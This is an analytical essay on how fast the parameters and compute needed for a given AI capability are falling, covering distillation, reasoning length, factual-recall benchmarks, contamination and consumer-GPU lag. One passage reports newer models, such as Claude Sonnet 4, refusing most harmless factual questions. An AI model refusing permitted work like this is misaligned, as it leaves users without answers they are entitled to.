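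Distillation makes training compute harder to measure, because the figure for the student model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an early language model, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. But it could not have existed without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. Synthetic training text raises the same problem, and it is one of the likely reasons for Microsoft's high efficiency.

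An estimate of how cheaply a newcomer can reproduce a capability should leave out the teacher, since it already exists. The teacher should be counted when the question is whether small models could keep improving without larger ones.

### Written reasoning as a substitute for parameters

A small model can also make up for its size by writing thousands of tokens of reasoning when it answers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as, on at least some benchmarks, as big an improvement as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Reasoning lets a model reach a given score with fewer parameters, and so less memory, but each answer takes more computation.

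At two operations per parameter for each token, a dense 70-billion-parameter model that answers in 400 tokens does about 5.6 × 10¹³ operations. A 4-billion-parameter model that reaches the same score with 8,000 tokens does 6.4 × 10¹³. The smaller model has 17.5 times fewer parameters but does 14% more computation. The true gap is wider, because generating each token also requires computation over all the earlier ones. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) includes this by adding up the computation for every token at its position in the text.

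The operation-based density that Xiao and colleagues suggest would capture this trade:

**density per operation = effective inference operations / actual inference operations**

The effective number is the number a reference model would need to get the same score. If the 70-billion-parameter model above is the reference, the 4-billion-parameter one has a density of 17.5 by parameters and 0.88 by operations. Xiao and colleagues left the operations-based version for future work. It also requires a rule for how long the reference models' answers should be.

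*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running reasoning models on benchmarks. Raising the effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond increased reasoning's share of the cost from 76.7% to 85.5%, and higher effort often brought only small gains in accuracy. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy in 19 models rises with computation per question, then levels off, sooner on easier tests. Longer answers can therefore replace only a limited number of parameters.

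The simplest way to remove this effect is to test both models without written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues come close to this by following the procedure of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores multiple-choice benchmarks by the probability a model gives each option, so the model cannot reason in writing. The four stable benchmarks are all scored this way, while MATH and IFEval require written answers. The lack of written reasoning probably explains why their attainable GPQA score at 10²⁴ training operations is only 42%, when Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained with slightly fewer, scores 62% on GPQA-Diamond in Epoch AI's tests.

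Since mid-2024, a given amount of training has produced roughly the same scores when models answer without written reasoning. Much of the recent fall in the parameter count needed for a given score on reasoning tests seems to come from teaching small models to reason at length.

### Why training compute falls at a different rate

Several researchers estimate how fast the training compute needed for a fixed capability is falling. Their estimates differ, and they can't be compared directly with a halving time for parameters.

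*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year. It models capability as k log F + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of methods and data. It estimates k from three generations of Llama models, because the models within each generation share a training recipe. With k = 0.168, and b rising by 0.297 a year among leading models, the yearly reduction is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold. The estimate depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give 5-fold and 4-fold, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. The full range is from no improvement to 50-fold.

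The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the paper fits a line through the models that set new records for the least training compute. A weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about 60-fold a year, while the median implies 16-fold.

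The two methods differ in ways that push the second figure up:

- The 60-fold estimate includes distilled models, while the 6-fold one drops them.
- The 60-fold estimate uses the cheapest model at each level, so a model whose compute is underestimated can easily set a record. The 6-fold estimate follows the most capable models.
- The 60-fold estimate takes reasoning models at their highest effort, without counting the extra computation per answer.

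The slopes also vary widely, which is another reason for caution. At one level of the index, the slope implies a fall of about 30,000-fold a year. The series for that level starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, by the available estimates. Methods can't have improved that much in a week. Without Grok 3 the slope is still about 3,000-fold, so that model isn't the only problem. The median of 16-fold is much less sensitive to such cases. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a similar calculation in its appendix, with a median of 10-fold and a range from 2-fold to 400-fold, but describes the method as unreliable. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter is also 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

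To compare any of these with a parameter rate, write r for the number of training tokens per parameter. Training compute is then 6rN², so:

**N = √(C / 6r)**

If the number of training tokens per parameter, r, stays constant, a 6-fold fall in compute reduces the parameter count only 2.4-fold. If r also rises 3.1-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for open-weight models, the parameter count falls by √(6 × 3.1), or 4.3-fold.

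| Yearly fall in training compute | Halving time for parameters, constant r | Halving time, r rising 3.1-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6-fold | 35 months | 10 months |
| 6-fold | 9.3 months | 5.7 months |
| 16-fold | 6.0 months | 4.3 months |
| 60-fold | 4.1 months | 3.2 months |

The 6-fold estimate therefore fits well with the 5.9-month halving time from comparing Chinchilla with Phi-3-mini. To get the densing law's 3.5 months, the compute needed would have to fall about 37-fold a year. This doesn't settle which rate is right, because the 6-fold estimate's range, from no improvement to 50-fold, corresponds to halving times between 15 and 3.3 months. The conversion also assumes that the smallest model to reach a score takes the least compute to train, which is often false because developers who want a very small model usually accept using more compute to train it.

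## Choosing what to test: reasoning and factual recall

Small models have caught up with larger ones much faster on some tests than on others. One pair of models in Epoch AI's data seems to be an extreme case. Hunyuan-4B-Instruct, which Tencent released in August 2025 with 4.2 billion parameters, scores 61.1% on GPQA-Diamond. A distillation of DeepSeek R1 with 33 billion parameters had scored 62% in January. Between the two, the parameter count halved about three times in 6.4 months, or once every 2.2 months. On MMLU-Pro, however, the smaller model scores only 51.9%, compared with 74% for the larger one.

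The 22-point gap comes from an unfair comparison. Tencent (2025) reports the 51.9% for the base model, Hunyuan-4B-Pretrain, not for the chat model that did well on GPQA-Diamond. The chat model's MMLU-Pro score could be much higher. Epoch AI's entry for the 7-billion-parameter version has the same problem.

Other models in the same data still suggest a difference between the two tests, though a smaller one. The smallest model to reach 74% on MMLU-Pro in January 2025 was another R1 distillation with 15 billion parameters, which scored only 48% on GPQA-Diamond. In May, a distillation with 8.2 billion parameters matched its MMLU-Pro score. That gives a halving time of 4.8 months on MMLU-Pro, compared with 2.2 months on GPQA-Diamond. The MMLU-Pro halving time could be shorter if Hunyuan-4B-Instruct scored high enough on that test.

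*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li's paper on estimating model sizes, shows the pattern more clearly in a larger sample. It collects developers' published scores for open-weight models and separates the effect of size from that of release date. The table shows how fast scores rose among models of the same size, and the share of score variation that size alone explains (R²).

| Test | Models | Rise at a fixed size, points per month | R² for size alone |
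| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 1.99 | 0.52 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

At a fixed size, models gained about 24 points a year on GPQA-Diamond and almost nothing on SimpleQA. Ten models are too few to rely on, and the exact rates for the other tests also call for caution, because GPQA-Diamond benefits a lot from long written reasoning, which newer models do more of, and MMLU scores are already near the maximum. The order of the tests is still plausible, with smaller gains on tests that depend more on stored facts.

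### Why facts take up space

A good method for solving equations works on all of them, so a model that learns a better method can answer more questions with the same number of parameters. But a model has to store facts such as the opening dates of universities separately, because knowing one date doesn't help with the next.

Li uses a founding year as an example. If a model can already place the year between 1500 and 2025, about 500 possibilities remain, and specifying the right one takes about 9 bits. Better training can't reduce that unless other information in the model narrows the range further.

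Li quotes two estimates of how many bits a model can store per parameter. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found about 2 by training models on made-up facts, and Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 with a different method. At those rates, a 4-billion-parameter model could hold 8 to 14 billion bits. That would be enough for roughly 0.9 to 1.6 billion founding years if it stored nothing else, but far fewer if it also had to link each year to a name.

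A parameter stored in 8 bits also can't hold more than 8 bits of information, as Sturgeon and Chan point out in their replication of Li's paper. Going from 2 bits per parameter to 8 would take only two doublings, or seven months at the densing law's rate. By the same argument, a model quantized to 4 bits per weight has almost no room above the 3.6-bit estimate.

This limits how much a model can store in total, but it doesn't determine the model's score on a particular test. A developer can raise a small model's score by training it more often on the facts the test covers, or by leaving out others. Li finds that recall depends heavily on how often a fact appears in text. For the best-known places and institutions in his test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47%, probably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it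 opened. So factual recall at a given size could improve for a while, but measurement is needed to tell whether it has.

### Li's 1,400 questions

Li published the first version of his test in April 2026 and has since revised it. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from well-known facts to very obscure ones:

- Tier 1 includes the capital of Norway.
- Tier 5 includes the founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine.
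- Tier 7 includes the country where Tadekho Hill is located.

OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, mostly easy ones. Another 557 come from the database Wikidata, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of supporting evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. Li wrote or collected the other 97.

Six models of increasing ability, from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, determine the tiers. A question goes in the tier of the weakest model that answers it correctly, and tier 7 holds the questions that all six get wrong. In the revised version, wrong answers and refusals both score zero, and the overall score is the average of the seven tier scores.

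To test whether recall has improved, Li fitted this formula to 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

**accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months**

N is the total parameter count, and β₂ is the monthly change in accuracy at a fixed size. The densing law's prediction for β₂ takes two steps:

1. Find what doubling the size is worth. β₁ is 0.149 when the formula leaves out the date, so doubling N adds 0.149 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.045. That is 4.5 percentage points.
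2. Spread that gain over one doubling time. If density doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size would gain 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or 0.0129 a month.

The measured value is 0.0013 a month, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. Dividing 0.045 by a monthly change turns it back into a halving time:

| Case | Monthly change | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted by the densing law | +0.0129 | 3.5 months |
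| Top of the 95% interval | +0.0033 | 14 months |
| Best estimate without models under 1 billion | +0.0020 | 23 months |
| Best estimate, all models | +0.0013 | 34 months |
| Bottom of the 95% interval | −0.0004 | none (recall gets worse) |

Even at the fast end of the interval, the parameter count needed for a given level of factual recall halves only about every 14 months, a quarter of the densing law's rate. The data are also consistent with no improvement.

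Individual models vary a lot around this trend. The next table shows some of Li's results for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The last column is the size at which a typical model gets the same score.

| Model | Released | Score | Typical size for that score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 37.6% | 7 billion |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 43.8% | 17 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 39.2% | 9 billion |
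| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 34.4% | 4 billion |
| Qwen3 8B (with reasoning) | April 2025 | 42.2% | 14 billion |
| Qwen3.5 9B (with reasoning) | 2026 | 44.1% | 18 billion |

Alibaba's Qwen models improved by almost ten points over three generations, so recall at this size can rise. But they started low, and the newest one only just beats Llama 3 8B from 2024. On GPQA-Diamond, Llama 3 8B scored 30% according to Epoch AI, while the 8-billion-parameter R1 distillation scored 61% only 13 months later.

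Google's models show the same contrast. The much smaller Gemma 4 E2B matches Gemma 3 27B on GPQA-Diamond. But on Li's questions, Gemma 4 31B scores only 47.0%, against 46.5% for Gemma 3 27B, though the 31B model's extra parameters alone should have added about a percentage point.

Written reasoning can't make up for missing facts either. Li compared 30 models with and without it and found that it raised scores by an average of 2.3 points. The gain was largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared in tier 7. Reasoning seems to help a model recall only facts it has already learned.

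### Reasons for caution about the flat trend

The densing law describes the densest model at each date, while Li's formula describes the average model, which could improve more slowly. This difference alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the same kind of formula shows rapid improvement on GPQA-Diamond.

Refusals are a more serious problem, because a model that knows a fact but declines to answer scores the same as one that doesn't know it. Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to 12% of tier 4 questions, compared with 35% for Llama 3 8B, so it probably lost points by refusing more often. Among closed models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and refused 85% of tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older model. If newer open-weight models also refuse more, their stored knowledge may have grown faster than their scores.

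The choice of questions may also exaggerate the effect of size. Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a weaker model in the set of six answered them correctly and a stronger one got them wrong. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also favors questions on which larger models do better.

Finally, the result depends on using total parameter counts. With active counts, the monthly change is 0.0084, about two-thirds of the densing law's prediction. Li considers this misleading, and I think he is right. A mixture-of-experts model stores facts in all its parameters, including those it doesn't use for a given token. Newer models more often have this design, so counting only active parameters makes them look smaller and their recall more impressive. Among mixture-of-experts models, total size explains 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for active size.

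### What the replication found

Sturgeon and Chan criticized many of the questions, as well as the floor that had inflated Li's size estimates. The expected answer to one question, which country Cape Simpson is in, is "Greenland", but Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. In another, the expected answer for Dan Suciu's field is "programming languages", but his most-cited work is on databases. About a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two well-cited researchers.

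The time result held up much better. In the original version, Li had estimated a change of −0.0010 a month from 96 models. Sturgeon and Chan repeated the analysis in several ways:

- They allowed each developer, and then each model family, to have its own average level.
- They removed the versions that reason in writing.
- They removed the open-weight models that Li had used to set the tiers.
- They scored the answers both with and without the floor.

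The monthly change stayed within 0.004 of zero in every check. The densing law predicts a change about three times that large, so even the most favorable check implies a halving time of roughly 10 months or more. Their scoring also penalized wrong answers, which makes refusing better than guessing, so refusals under Li's newer scoring are unlikely to be the only reason for the flat trend.

Sturgeon and Chan disagree with Li mainly about what his result means. Li calls it a falsification of the densing law. They say he has shown only that the law fails on his questions, and that nobody intended it to cover factual recall. Their reading seems better to me, because Xiao and colleagues measured density on five benchmarks, three of which test mathematics or programming and none of which is a pure test of recall. Li's own paper accepts that the law holds for reasoning and following instructions,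 so the disagreement is partly about the word "falsification". On either reading, a 3.5-month halving time shouldn't be applied to factual knowledge.

Li's revised paper responds to their criticisms. It drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant, and removes 89 questions. It now gives parameter estimates as ranges, such as 1.5 to 15.1 trillion for GPT-5.5. With those changes, the estimated time trend moved from slightly below zero to slightly above it, but neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

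### Newer evidence from Japanese finance exams

*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested 12 recent models on 321 questions from six Japanese finance exams. All the exams took place in 2026, after the training cutoff dates that developers stated for the models, so the questions can't have leaked into training. Many of the questions depend on details of Japanese tax law or banking rules.

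Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8% overall, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83.4%. The gap depends heavily on the exam:

| Exam | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Qwen3.8 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nissho bookkeeping | 100.0% | 96.8% | 87.4% |
| Zensho bookkeeping | 98.0% | 92.9% | 79.8% |
| Financial planning | 100.0% | 87.7% | 39.5% |
| Tax accountancy | 79.4% | 48.1% | 28.8% |

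The bookkeeping exams mostly ask for calculated amounts, and the open-weight models do fairly well on them. They fall much further behind on financial planning and tax. The tax exam requires essays and long calculations, so its format could explain part of that gap, but the financial planning exam consists of multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Sugiura and colleagues found that most of the models' mistakes came from missing knowledge and few from calculation errors.

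We can't calculate a halving time from these results because the developers of the closed models haven't published parameter counts. The gap could also reflect how much Japanese text each developer used. Still, the results suggest that the difference between reasoning and recall matters for the newest models and for professional knowledge, not only for obscure trivia.

### Looking facts up

A model that can search documents doesn't need to store every fact it uses. When Sugiura and colleagues gave the models a terminal and web access, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one shrank from 12 points to about 4, but the models' ranking changed little. A model still has to choose what to search for, recognize a good source and apply what it finds.

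Slow progress on factual recall therefore matters less to someone choosing a small model if the model will have access to the right documents. Progress in reading and reasoning, which has been much faster, is then more relevant. But long documents take up memory just as long answers do, so a small model that reads them can lose much of its advantage.

When a model can search, its benchmark score reflects both the model and the search tool, so a paired comparison should give both models the same tool or none. On public tests, testers should also block access to the answer key, because a model with web access may find it.

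### How leaked questions inflate density

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or close copies of them. Tuning to a benchmark is less blatant, and might involve training on many questions of the same style or choosing training data by how much it raises the score. Contamination and tuning can both make a small model look as capable as a larger one when it isn't.

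Memorized answers can affect density more than they affect the score. The table assumes that a model has memorized the answers to some share of the questions and performs normally on the rest. It uses the invented coefficients from the worked example of converting scores to sizes. The last column shows how much progress the error would look like if density doubled every 3.5 months.

| True score | Share memorized | Measured score | Effective size overstated | Apparent progress |
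| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 10% | 68.5% | 1.5 times | 2.1 months |
| 65% | 20% | 72% | 2.5 times | 4.6 months |
| 75% | 10% | 77.5% | 1.9 times | 3.3 months |
| 75% | 20% | 80% | 5.1 times | 8.2 months |

Contamination makes the measured decline look too fast only if newer models are more contaminated. That is likely for a public benchmark, because copies of its questions spread across the web over time and developers have more reason to aim for a high score once the benchmark becomes popular.

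However, the rise in density is too large for moderate contamination to explain. If contamination inflated the measured density of Gemma 2 9B by a factor of 1.5 but did not affect that of LLaMA, the corrected doubling time between them would be 113 days instead of 100. If it inflated the density by a factor of 2.5, the doubling time would be 137 days.

Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely than others to be optimized for specific benchmarks, so they may be further behind in real use than their scores suggest, but it doesn't estimate by how much. Zhang and colleagues checked for contamination in a mathematics competition, but they didn't look at small models separately, so their results don't settle this either.

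*JFinBench* offers some indirect evidence that developers concentrate on popular tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro reportedly beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of using a computer through text commands, but trails it by ten points on the finance exams. Sugiura and colleagues suggest that open-weight models have nearly caught up in the areas their developers prioritize, but not in specialized ones. This needn't involve leaked questions, and it is reasonable to train a model to be good at programming. But a halving time measured only on popular tests will be too short for work that developers pay less attention to.

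### Checking a match with new questions

The best way to check whether a small model really matches a larger one is to test both on questions that neither could have seen:

1. Find a test of the same skill that is private, or that appeared after the newer model's training data ended.
2. Run both models with the same prompts, tools and limits on answer length.
3. Compare their scores with each other, not with their scores on the old test, since the new questions may simply be harder.
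4. If the small model falls behind, find the older model that it does match and recalculate the halving time.

For example, suppose a 4-billion-parameter model matches a 32-billion-parameter model from a year earlier on a public benchmark. The parameter count needed has then halved three times, or once every 4 months. If the smaller model matches only a 16-billion-parameter model from that earlier date on the new test, the count has halved twice, or once every 6 months.

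New tests are often too small to detect small differences between models. If two models each score near 50% on 321 equally weighted questions, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 8 points, assuming their results are independent. A smaller gap could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models question by question usually narrows the margin, because both tend to miss the same questions.

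Keeping a test private prevents leaks but makes its mistakes harder to find. Sturgeon and Chan could identify Li's ambiguous questions only because he had published them. Replacing the questions regularly avoids much of this conflict because testers can publish each old set once they have a new one. Li says his method can produce a new set about different people and places in a few hours of computing time, though his experience suggests that someone should check the answers. Sugiura and colleagues needed about 12 hours of human checking to turn six exams into a benchmark, and most of those exams will have new editions that could supply new questions.

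## Measuring how soon frontier scores run on a home graphics card

Someone with a gaming computer may care less about parameter counts than about how long it takes before a model as good as today's best runs on that computer. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured that wait directly, for a single top gaming card costing under $2,500. Their procedure, which produced the lag of 6 to 12 months quoted at the start, has four steps:

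1. Calculate the largest model that fits in the card's memory.
2. Find the best-scoring open-weight models below that size at each date.
3. Fit one line to those models' scores over time and another to the frontier's.
4. Average the time between the two lines.

### How large a model fits

A running model needs memory for three things:

**memory = weights + key-value cache + overhead**

Epoch AI assumes 4-bit weights, which take about 0.54 bytes per parameter in practice. Memory fragmentation and the software that runs the card add about 2 gibibytes (GiB, 2³⁰ bytes each) of overhead.

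Long answers take up so much memory because the key-value cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. To choose the next token, each layer of the network compares the current position with all the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. The cache stores these lists so that the model does not have to recalculate them at every step. Epoch AI's figure of 6.6 GiB for 8,000 tokens assumes 8 bits per number.

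Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and its successor, the RTX 5090, has 32. The sum for each card, in GiB, goes like this:

| | RTX 4090, 8,000 tokens | RTX 5090, 8,000 tokens | RTX 5090, 20,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card's memory | 22.4 | 29.8 | 29.8 |
| Minus overhead | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Minus cache | 6.6 | 6.6 | 15.0 |
| Left for weights | 13.8 | 21.2 | 12.8 |
| Largest model at 0.54 bytes per parameter | 27 billion | 42 billion | 25 billion |

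Epoch AI rounds the 42 billion down to 40 billion. The last column matters because reasoning models averaged up to 20,000 tokens per answer in 2025. At that length, the RTX 5090 holds a smaller model than the RTX 4090 does at 8,000 tokens, and the RTX 4090's limit drops to about 11 billion parameters.

These limits look too low for recent models, which have much smaller caches. The size of a cache in bytes is:

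**2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens**

The 2 is for the key and the value. Heads are the parallel units that do the comparing. In older designs, each head has its own keys and values, but in many newer models several heads share one set.

Nanbeige4.3-33B, for example, which the research team of a Chinese recruitment platform released in October 2026, would need 112 gigabytes to store the keys and values for its full context of 524,288 tokens at 16 bits per number. Le Fil IA's *Nanbeige publie Nanbeige4.3-33B, un modèle ouvert de 33 milliards de paramètres* (2026), an article written by AI agents, lists 52 layers, each with 56 heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. With 128 numbers in each key and each value, the model stores 106,496 numbers per token. Maldonado's *Nanbeige 4.3 33B* (2026) gives the same memory figure.

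At 8 bits, 8,000 tokens take only 0.8 GiB. Without sharing they would take 5.6, close to Epoch AI's assumption. With the smaller cache, the limit rises to about 39 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 54 billion on the RTX 5090, and going to 20,000 tokens lowers the second figure only to 51 billion. (Epoch AI also treats the advertised memory as decimal gigabytes. Manufacturers build graphics memory in binary sizes, so the true limits are probably a few billion higher still.)

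### Two trend lines and the gap between them

Epoch AI looked for the best models with up to 28 billion parameters for the period when the RTX 4090 was the top card, and up to 40 billion for the period after the RTX 5090 replaced it. It drew candidates from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which closed in February 2025, and from Artificial Analysis. It then fitted straight lines to the top scores. S-shaped curves, which suit percentages better, gave very similar results.

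| Measure | Average lag |
| --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| LMArena | 12.4 months |

The first three measures overlap because the index at that time included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. LMArena instead uses votes from visitors to its website, who choose between two anonymous answers. The site turns these votes into ratings like those used in chess.

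A single model's lag can differ greatly from the average. The next table gives each small model's lag behind the first frontier model in Epoch AI's data that scored at least as high on GPQA-Diamond.

| Small model | Released | Score | First frontier model to reach it | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-medium | April 2024 | 33% | Claude 2, July 2023 | 9.4 months |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 36% | GPT-4 Preview, November 2023 | 7.6 months |
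| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 57.5% | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3.0 months |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | March 2025 | 66.1% | o1, December 2024 | 3.4 months |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 74% | o1, December 2024 | 7.3 months |

The last two models, both from LG, are matched to o1 even though their scores differ by eight points. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier jumps from 62% to 75% with the release of o1, so any score in between gets o1's release date. The data leave out o1-preview, an earlier version from September 2024, so the lag for EXAONE-Deep-32B is probably too short. Fitting lines smooths out such jumps, which is the main reason to prefer that method when frontier releases are few and widely spaced.

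When the two trend lines aren't parallel, the lag between them depends on the score. On LMArena, the best models that run on a home card gained 125 points a year, while frontier models gained 80. The lag therefore shrinks by about 5.4 months for each 100-point increase in rating, and the 12.4-month average combines much longer lags at low ratings with shorter ones at high ratings.

On LMArena, Gemma 2 27B lagged the frontier by 7.6 months, Gemma 3 27B by 4.6 and a July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 7.8, all well below the 12.4-month average. The average is probably higher because the earliest small models had lower ratings than any frontier model in the data, so their lag depends on extending the frontier line back before June 2023. The average is therefore weak evidence that users wait longer than benchmarks suggest.

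### Choices that change the lag

Changing the card partway through mixes gains from better models with gains from better hardware. Raising the limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters is half a doubling, which would equal 1.8 months of model progress at the densing law's rate. Benchmark scores give a roughly similar estimate. By early August 2025, the best GPQA-Diamond score in the data was 74% for models under the 40-billion limit and 68.9% for models under 28 billion. The frontier had been gaining about 2.2 points a month, so the five-point gap equals a little over two months of progress.

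Differences between testers can matter as much. For the small models, Epoch AI uses Artificial Analysis scores where it can, then its own, and then the developers', which tend to be slightly higher. Its frontier scores on GPQA-Diamond come from its own collection, which lists the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 60%, five points above the average of Epoch AI's own 16 runs. A five-point error in one line would move the lag by about two months.

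The memory rule also puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage, because total size determines what fits and they usually score below dense models of the same total size. A user can run a bigger model by moving some of the weights to the computer's main memory or quantizing below 4 bits, with some loss of speed or quality. Epoch AI expects these methods to shorten the lag only modestly.

Epoch AI suspects that small models are more often tuned to benchmarks, which would inflate their scores, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than 7 months.

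### From a lag to a halving time

Suppose a frontier model with N_f parameters reaches some score, and a card can hold N_c. If the required size then halves every h months, the wait until a model with that score fits on the card is:

**lag = h × log₂(N_f / N_c)**

If the required parameter count halves every 3.5 months, it halves 2.1 times over a 7.4-month lag, a 4.3-fold reduction. A capability that needs 40 billion parameters at the end of the lag would have needed about 170 billion at the start. The next table gives the starting size for other combinations.

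| Halving time | Frontier size, 7.4-month lag | Frontier size, 12.4-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 520 billion | 2.9 trillion |
| 3.5 months | 173 billion | 466 billion |
| 6 months | 94 billion | 168 billion |

Most of these sizes are far below the usual estimates for frontier models. The outside estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion parameters, and Li's range for GPT-5.5 begins at 1.5 trillion. Getting from 1.8 trillion to 40 billion takes 5.5 halvings, or 19 months at the densing law's rate. Doing it in 7.4 months would require a halving every 1.3 months.

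The best explanation is that frontier models are much larger than their scores require. The formula assumes that N_f is the smallest size that could have reached the score at the time, but frontier developers aim for the highest score, not the smallest model. Two open-weight models from 2026 show how large the gap can be. In June, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) ranked GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, first among open-weight models. In August, Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, and the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that it was only one point behind.

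A much smaller model than GLM-5.2 could probably already have reached its score in June, at least on the tests in that index. Treating that pair as a trend would imply a halving time of 12 days, and no training method improves that fast.

Part of the gap comes from counting all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion per token. A common rule of thumb treats such a model as equivalent to a dense one whose size is the geometric mean of the total and per-token counts, which here is √(744 × 40), or about 173 billion. This matches the size in the table only by coincidence. The rule is also rough. It gives about 10 billion for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but that model's GPQA-Diamond score is what a dense Qwen3 model with about 19 billion parameters would be expected to get.

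Frontier models may also be smaller than people assume. Some of the frontier scores in Epoch AI's data come from OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI sells as smaller and cheaper, though it hasn't published their sizes. In April 2025, for example, o4-mini tied with the full-size o3 at 83% on GPQA-Diamond.

Finally, both inputs to the formula may be wrong for this purpose. One pair of models in the same data implies a halving time of 2.2 months on GPQA-Diamond, and at that rate a 7.4-month lag implies a frontier size of about 410 billion parameters. A practical lag of 12 months at the densing law's rate implies 430 billion. Using both changes together gives 1.75 trillion, almost the estimate for GPT-4. That match doesn't make either input right, but these results show that a lag gives little information about a halving time unless the frontier models' sizes are known.

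### The best models for one card in late 2026

The most intelligent model that a consumer graphics card can run depends on the card. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, Artificial Analysis called it the most intelligent model for a consumer graphics card, in a post that Willison (2025) quoted. But an RTX 5090 can also run the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and EXAONE 4.0 32B, which scored 53 and 51 on the Intelligence Index in Epoch AI's data, compared with 49 for gpt-oss-20b.

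By April 2026, newer models scored far higher than gpt-oss-20b. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B a score of 42 on a harder version of the index, the same as GPT-5 at medium effort. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at low effort, and gpt-oss-20b scored about 24. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and Google released Gemma 4 31B on April 2, 2026, so the lag was 7.8 months, or more if an earlier frontier model had already reached 39.

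Neither model matched GPT-5 on factual knowledge. On a test that adds points for correct answers and deducts them for wrong ones, the two small models scored −42 and −45, and both versions of GPT-5 scored −10. The lag for stored facts is therefore longer than eight months, but this comparison doesn't show how much longer.

Qwen3.8 27B shortened the lag on the overall index. Artificial Analysis dates its release to August 14, 2026. Finding the frontier model it matches takes an indirect route:

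1. Qwen3.8 27B scored about the same as GLM-5.2, one point lower.
2. In June, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matched GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach its score.
3. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026.

That makes the lag at release 5.3 months. Artificial Analysis revised the index slightly between June and August, and a one-point difference could move the match to an earlier or later model, so the estimate can't be much more precise than four to six months.

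The current leader is slightly better. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks models on its Progress Index, a scale built with item response theory to compare models across versions of its tests:

| Model | Total parameters | Progress Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 306 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, highest effort | 27 billion | 303 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, low effort | 27 billion | 283 |
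| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 263 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 27 billion | 262 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 36 billion | 261 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 254 |

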